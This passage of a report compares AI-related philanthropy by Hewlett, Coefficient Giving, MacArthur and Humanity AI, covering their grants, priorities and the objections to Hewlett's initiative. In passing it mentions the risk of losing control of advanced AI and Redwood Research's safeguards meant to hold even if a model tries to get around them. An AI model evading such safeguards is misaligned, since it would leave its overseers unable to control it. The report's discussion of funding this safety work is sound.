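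Sugarman is leading the start-up phase. Hewlett advertised for a permanent head in *Head of Emerging Technology and Security Initiative* (2026), with applications due by 28 August. The new head is to choose grantees, map the field, organise meetings and find other funders to share the costs. The head is also responsible for proposing revisions to the initiative's strategy as the technology changes.

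### Miller's case for independent institutions

Miller set out the reasoning for the initiative in April 2026, three months before its launch, in RealClearPolicy's *AI Governance Gap Needs Oversight* (2026). Miller argued that government moves too slowly to manage AI's effects on security, while industry moves fast, and that neither can close the governance gap alone. In Miller's view, universities, think tanks and charities have expertise independent of both, and foundations can think further ahead.

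Miller also thinks that enthusiasm and "doomerism" dominate discussion of AI and leave little room for experts to work out a consensus. The people who lose most are what Miller calls a "triple middle": working and middle-class people worried about jobs and prices, voters tired of ideological conflict, and regions that depend on manufacturing and farming. In Miller's view, independent institutions could speak to people across these divides, and innovation needs public trust to succeed.

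Miller then applied this to American infrastructure, where hospitals, power grids and traffic systems have many separate operators, weak defences and too little money for protection. According to Miller, attackers could already use AI to take over hospitals or cripple air traffic control. Miller also warned that AI is speeding up biological discovery too quickly for safety systems to adapt, and that someone might one day make smallpox with desktop equipment.

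There is a good case that a gap exists, but a weaker one that grantees can fill it. A think tank cannot make a hospital replace its old software or stop a company from releasing a model, so it has to persuade someone who can. The Cyber Initiative also relied on persuasion, with disputed results. Virginia's study partly avoids this problem because it would produce evidence that governments and companies lack, no matter whose advice they follow.

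Miller's description of the early grants also differs from what the recipients have published. Miller wrote that the work focused on preventing technological surprise and on defences against a large cyberattack by foreign actors. The work of Hoover's lab fits the first aim, but Vanderbilt's main project is about propaganda. Vanderbilt could use the flexible part of its grant for cyber defence, or the unnamed recipients may be doing that work.

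### Objections and Hewlett's answers

The initiative seems to have attracted little published criticism so far, but Hewlett's own documents raise several difficulties, some of which the foundation has addressed.

Working with technology companies could weaken the independence that Miller's argument depends on. Hewlett says it will engage with companies on shared safety and security goals while protecting the independence of civil society. Its announcement includes no rules for doing so, and the new head is expected to seek corporate partners for joint funding, according to the job advertisement. Hewlett's staff raised the same concern about company money in 2014. Some cooperation is hard to avoid, though. CSET's study of GPT-3, for example, depended on access from OpenAI. Accepting access to models seems easier to defend than accepting money, particularly if grantees can publish whatever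 they find.

The initiative's focus on near-term problems may leave out some of the most serious ones. Neither the July announcement nor Miller's article discusses the risk that people lose control of an advanced AI system. Both are mainly about hostile people misusing the technology and weaknesses in the systems they might attack. Hewlett defends the focus as practical and based on evidence, in keeping with Bill Hewlett's belief in experiment, and wants to fund work on problems that deserve more attention from foundations. Sugarman added that the current debate leaves ordinary people's questions about safety and their families unanswered. These reasons explain the choice but don't show that longer-term risks matter less. An advantage of near-term projects is that Hewlett can check their results before deciding on further grants.

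Hewlett's aim of supporting American leadership could conflict with its aim of helping other governments write rules. An allied government might, for example, want stricter limits on American AI companies than Washington does. The Cyber Initiative avoided this problem by taking no side on policy outcomes. Hewlett did not say in its announcement which aim would come first.

Hewlett's way of choosing grantees may also favour organisations it already knows. Inside Philanthropy's *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* (2026) describes the new area as "apparently proactive", meaning staff seem to look for grantees themselves, and predicts that established universities, think tanks and research centres will have the best chance. Three of the four known recipients are universities or part of one, and Stanford was already a major grantee of the Cyber Initiative. Sugarman also sits on the board of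 the Institute for Security and Technology, a past grantee, though it has no known grant under the new initiative. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund had a similar weakness. Hewlett has partly anticipated the problem by asking in the advertisement that the new head look for rising experts who do not yet get enough attention.

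## How does Hewlett's AI giving compare with that of Coefficient Giving and MacArthur?

Coefficient Giving spends far more on AI than the Hewlett Foundation does. It committed $351 million to AI safety and security in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Hewlett's new initiative has a target of about $20 million a year for AI, biotechnology and quantum computing together. The MacArthur Foundation seems closer to Hewlett in scale, but its yearly total for AI is unconfirmed.

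The funders also have different priorities. Coefficient Giving tries to prevent catastrophes, Hewlett concentrates on security threats, and MacArthur wants the public to have more say over how companies and governments use AI. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

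Hewlett has pledged $100 million, and Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes MacArthur, has pledged $500 million. Coefficient Giving's $351 million, by contrast, is money it has already committed, although its figure for 2026 is partly a forecast.

Humanity AI's members jointly spend a pooled fund, and each also makes its own aligned grants towards the same goals. The $500 million seems to cover both, so adding MacArthur's aligned grants to it would count them twice.

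The funders' grant terms also differ. Coefficient Giving recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. If Coefficient Giving counts such a grant in full in the year of approval, as Hewlett does, its total for that year includes money the grantee will receive later.

The two funders' figures also cover different subjects. Hewlett's target covers three technologies, whereas Coefficient Giving reports biosecurity separately. Coefficient Giving describes its AI total as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". It is unclear whether that includes policy grants, so the total is a poor guide to Coefficient Giving's spending on AI governance.

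### What each funder bought at CSET

Hewlett and Open Philanthropy both funded CSET. The first three grants in the table appear in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | 5 years | Launching CSET |
| Open Philanthropy | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Unconfirmed | General support |
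| Open Philanthropy | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | 3 years | General support, particularly for work on security and AI |
| Hewlett | 2019 to 2024 | $5,275,000 | Three grants of 1 to 3 years | CyberAI, then CSET as a whole |

Open Philanthropy's three grants come to $101.92 million, about 19 times Hewlett's total, and it may have given more since. It also gave CSET $3.33 million for work outside AI, on biological research that could be misused. That grant probably explains why *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, reported a larger sum than the August award alone.

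Open Philanthropy was funding a new institution. It expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, and thought the results would depend on how well their advisers understood the technology. It also worried that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents and can feed an arms race. It saw Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency, as a founder who had standing in government and took these dangers seriously.

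Open Philanthropy was unusually frank about the risks in its grant write-up. It wrote that useful advice might be impossible so early, that attention from a security think tank might lead to premature and harmful regulation, and that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Dewey Murdick was director by the time The Hoya reported the 2021 money, so the change of leader evidently did not end the relationship. Murdick said the new money let CSET look for the problems that mattered most to agencies and Congress.

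Hewlett funded a line of research, CyberAI, at Open Philanthropy's centre. CyberAI's leader, Ben Buchanan, was on the founding team that Open Philanthropy described in January 2019, ten months before Hewlett's first grant. Hewlett could therefore fund one subject without paying to build a think tank. The project depended on the centre, which would have existed without Hewlett.

A second donor can still be worth more than its share of the budget. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that policy groups need varied funders because their sources of money affect how others see them. Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees don't want any single donor to provide most of their income. By 2021, Open Philanthropy had provided nearly all of CSET's money, and Hewlett's grants were too small to change this.

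### Why the order is reversed at Berkeley

At UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Hewlett was the founder, with its $15 million grant of 2014, and Open Philanthropy was the small donor. Open Philanthropy's direct grants for its AI work add up to $245,000:

- $25,000 in July 2021 for AI standards, recorded in Good Ventures' *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity — AI Standards*. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.
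- $20,000 in April 2022, which Open Philanthropy gave for the same work.
- $200,000 in 2024, which Open Philanthropy gave for risk management frameworks and the analysis of AI standards.

The true figure for this line of work is higher because, alongside each gift, Open Philanthropy also funded related work through a separate organisation, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The amounts of that funding are unconfirmed.

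Hewlett's founding grant was about 60 times as large as the three gifts combined, but Open Philanthropy gave $245,000 in AI-specific grants and Hewlett gave none. The gifts match some of the centre's most useful AI output, such as its guide to managing the risks of general-purpose models, though it is unconfirmed which donor paid for which publication.

The funder that founds a centre pays for salaries and offices through its uncertain early years, while later donors can add a project at little cost. The totals given to CSET and Berkeley therefore reflect which funder came first more than how much either cared about AI.

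### Coefficient Giving's programme

Coefficient Giving has published these totals:

| Year | AI safety and security | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

The two subjects together received $416 million in 2025, about 21 times Hewlett's planned yearly average. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, three and a half times what Hewlett hopes to spend by 2031.

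In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. Coefficient Giving has since explained the increase in its AI giving partly by its belief that AI could transform the world within a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough by then to use the money well.

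An outside estimate of Coefficient Giving's 2025 total, from *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), is somewhat higher, at $400 million. It is based on public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, so the difference may be one of definition. The same table ranks the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy second, at $60 million, and includes a forecast of $20 million from Schmidt Sciences in 2026. It omits Hewlett and MacArthur. Hewlett's initiative would be about the size of Schmidt's AI safety giving if all of its money went to AI, but only part of it will.

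Coefficient Giving spends much of its money on technical research, which Hewlett has mostly not funded. Coefficient's technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, across more than 200 grants. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. That one grant exceeds Hewlett's entire five-year target. Redwood Research, which develops safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. The closest equivalent among Hewlett's known grants is the part of the Virginia project that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.

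The gap is probably smaller on governance, but Coefficient Giving is likely still ahead. Open Philanthropy's 2020 list of its grants, *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, estimated that over 90 per cent of the founding CSET grant went to AI governance. Spread evenly from 2019 through 2025, CSET's $101.92 million comes to nearly $15 million a year, about three-quarters of what Hewlett plans to spend yearly on all three technologies. Coefficient Giving has also funded RAND and the Center for a New American Security to study controls built into AI chips and ways to stop thieves from copying models. In 2026 it hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

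Coefficient Giving has also simplified its approval process, so a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. It took 12 days from its first discussion with the founder, Jacob Tsimerman, to approve $10 million for an institute that will draw mathematicians into AI safety. Fast approval helps when the technology moves quickly, but it leaves less time to find weaknesses in a proposal, and it had drawbacks at the 2017 ethics fund.

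### MacArthur's programmes

MacArthur funds AI governance through a standing programme, described in the foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest*. The programme supports research, policy development and practice on evaluating and auditing AI systems and holding their makers to account. Most of this work concerns whether AI is accurate, trustworthy and fair to the people it affects. Like Hewlett in the later years of its cyber grantmaking, MacArthur gives general field support to a limited number of anchor organisations.

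In February 2026 the MacArthur Foundation announced $10 million in aligned grants for Humanity AI. Its *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* lists eight recipients, whose grants add up to the full amount.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2,000,000 | Expanding its work on national security and AI |
| Brookings Institution | $2,000,000 | Helping decision makers understand AI and write policy |
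| London School of Economics | $2,000,000 | A global forum on AI and social science |
| New America | $1,000,000 | A global dialogue on AI and geopolitics |
| Pulitzer Center | $1,000,000 | A network of journalists who report on AI |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1,000,000 | Measuring AI's effects on the economy and workforce |
| Data & Society | $500,000 | Civic engagement and public discussion of AI |
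| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $500,000 | AI infrastructure for civil society |

MacArthur's grants overlap with the areas Hewlett funds more than MacArthur's language about people and communities would suggest. AI Now's grant is for work on national security, and New America's is for work on relations between countries. AI Now and Data & Society also received money from the 2017 ethics fund, so Hewlett once indirectly helped fund organisations that MacArthur now supports.

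MacArthur Foundation's *AI Opportunity* describes a third strand, a programme on AI, the economy and work, with particular attention to young people in Chicago, AI that communities help to develop, and uses of AI by nonprofits. Its budget is unconfirmed, and MacArthur was still developing the grantmaking strategy when it described the programme. The programme is mostly about who benefits from AI, and only some of it is likely to count as governance.

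### Humanity AI

Ten foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reported. They chose five areas: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the pooled fund, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

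The coalition announced its first pooled grants on 12 May 2026, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Only $8 million of the $18 million announced had recipients at that point. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Council on Foreign Relations, Partnership on AI and the labour-focused group TechEquity. The other $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society on how communities can influence the way others build and use AI. The project will begin with meetings in public libraries, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

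The remaining $10 million was for an open call, which Humanity AI (2026) launched on 10 September. US nonprofits could apply until 21 October for community-led projects, and the organisers particularly wanted applicants who had never seen AI as part of their work. The call covered education, labour and culture, but not the coalition's other two areas, democracy and security. An open call reaches groups that foundation staff don't know, and Hewlett's initiative and the 2017 fund both did little to reach such groups. It is much less certain that small local groups can influence the companies that build the largest models.

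Hewlett is not among the founding partners of the Humanity AI coalition. The coalition lists them as the Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. It did not state a reason for Hewlett's absence in its announcements, and it invited more funders to join when it launched.

The pledge averages $100 million a year, five times Hewlett's target. If the founding partners all gave the same amount, each would give $10 million a year, but their shares are not public.

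### The case for each set of priorities

Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropy should go where markets fail badly and the stakes are highest. Companies have weak commercial reasons to invest in safety. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* names three dangers: extreme misuse such as the design of bioweapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and changes so rapid that they destabilise relations between countries. Coefficient Giving funds ways to see what models can do, safeguards against the worst outcomes, and training for people who will work on both.

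For years Open Philanthropy did not support particular laws, because it could not tell which ones would help. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its governance grants, illustrated the problem in 2020 with a hypothetical $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. Adding a 20 per cent chance of 100 units of harm cuts the expected value to 20 units and doubles the cost of each to $50,000. Tighter regulation seemed to carry this kind of risk, since it might push AI development towards countries with lower safety standards. Research and training looked safer. Hewlett's staff had been similarly cautious about cybersecurity in 2014.

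Coefficient Giving has since taken more definite positions. Berger and Oehlsen include California's SB 53, a law on safety practices at large AI developers, among the work they find valuable. They are usually sceptical of regulation that would do little about worst-case risks, and they often find rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive.

MacArthur's priorities differ from Coefficient Giving's. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, argues that the stakes are too high to leave decisions to a few companies and their leaders. Humanity AI's idea of security includes harms from driverless cars and automated credit and lending decisions, which Coefficient Giving ranks lower. A lender's biased software affects people today and auditors can measure the bias, whereas a catastrophe from advanced AI would be much worse but there is less to measure before it happens. People who think such a catastrophe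 is plausible within a few years have good reason to favour Coefficient Giving's priorities, while those who doubt it, or who think institutions learn to govern large risks by practising on small ones, will find MacArthur's more sensible.

MacArthur's coalition also appeals to public opinion. The Ford Foundation cites Pew Research Center surveys in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 55 per cent wanted more control over how it is used in their lives. The surveys are decent evidence that people want a say, but they don't show that library meetings or research grants will give them one.

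Hewlett argues that independent institutions should deal with near-term security threats, a position somewhere between those of the other two funders. Its Virginia study is close to Coefficient Giving's interests. Coefficient Giving has supported LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark that developers use to test models before release, and the study bears on whether such scores mean much in practice. The work could be useful to Coefficient Giving even if it suggests that they don't.

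All three funders hope that outside experts can change what governments do. In a well-known precedent, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force in 1991 on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. Its members briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill that year to help former Soviet states dismantle their arsenals. Open Philanthropy cites this as an inspiration for its AI grants. But the example may not be typical, since funders tend to remember the reports that led to laws. The senators and their staff were also working on a similar plan before the briefing, so the case is better evidence that expert advice can help politicians who already want to act than that it can persuade reluctant ones.

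The table below sets out the main programmes. The yearly figures are averages of pledges except for Coefficient Giving's.

| Funder and programme | Main aim | Amount | Period | Per year | Typical recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | Preventing catastrophes from advanced AI | $351 million committed | 2025 | $351 million | Technical research groups, think tanks, training programmes |
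| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | The same | Over $1 billion forecast | 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same, with larger grants and more new organisations |
| Hewlett, Emerging Technology and Security Initiative | Security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing | $100 million target | Through 2031 | About $20 million | Universities and think tanks |
| MacArthur, aligned grants | Public accountability and informed policy | $10 million | Announced February 2026 | Unconfirmed | Think tanks, research institutes, a journalism centre |
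| MacArthur, AI Opportunity | Wider access to AI's economic benefits | Unconfirmed | In development | Unconfirmed | Not yet known |
| Humanity AI, ten foundations together | Public influence over AI | $500 million pledged | Five years from October 2025 | $100 million | Advocacy, research, journalism and community groups |
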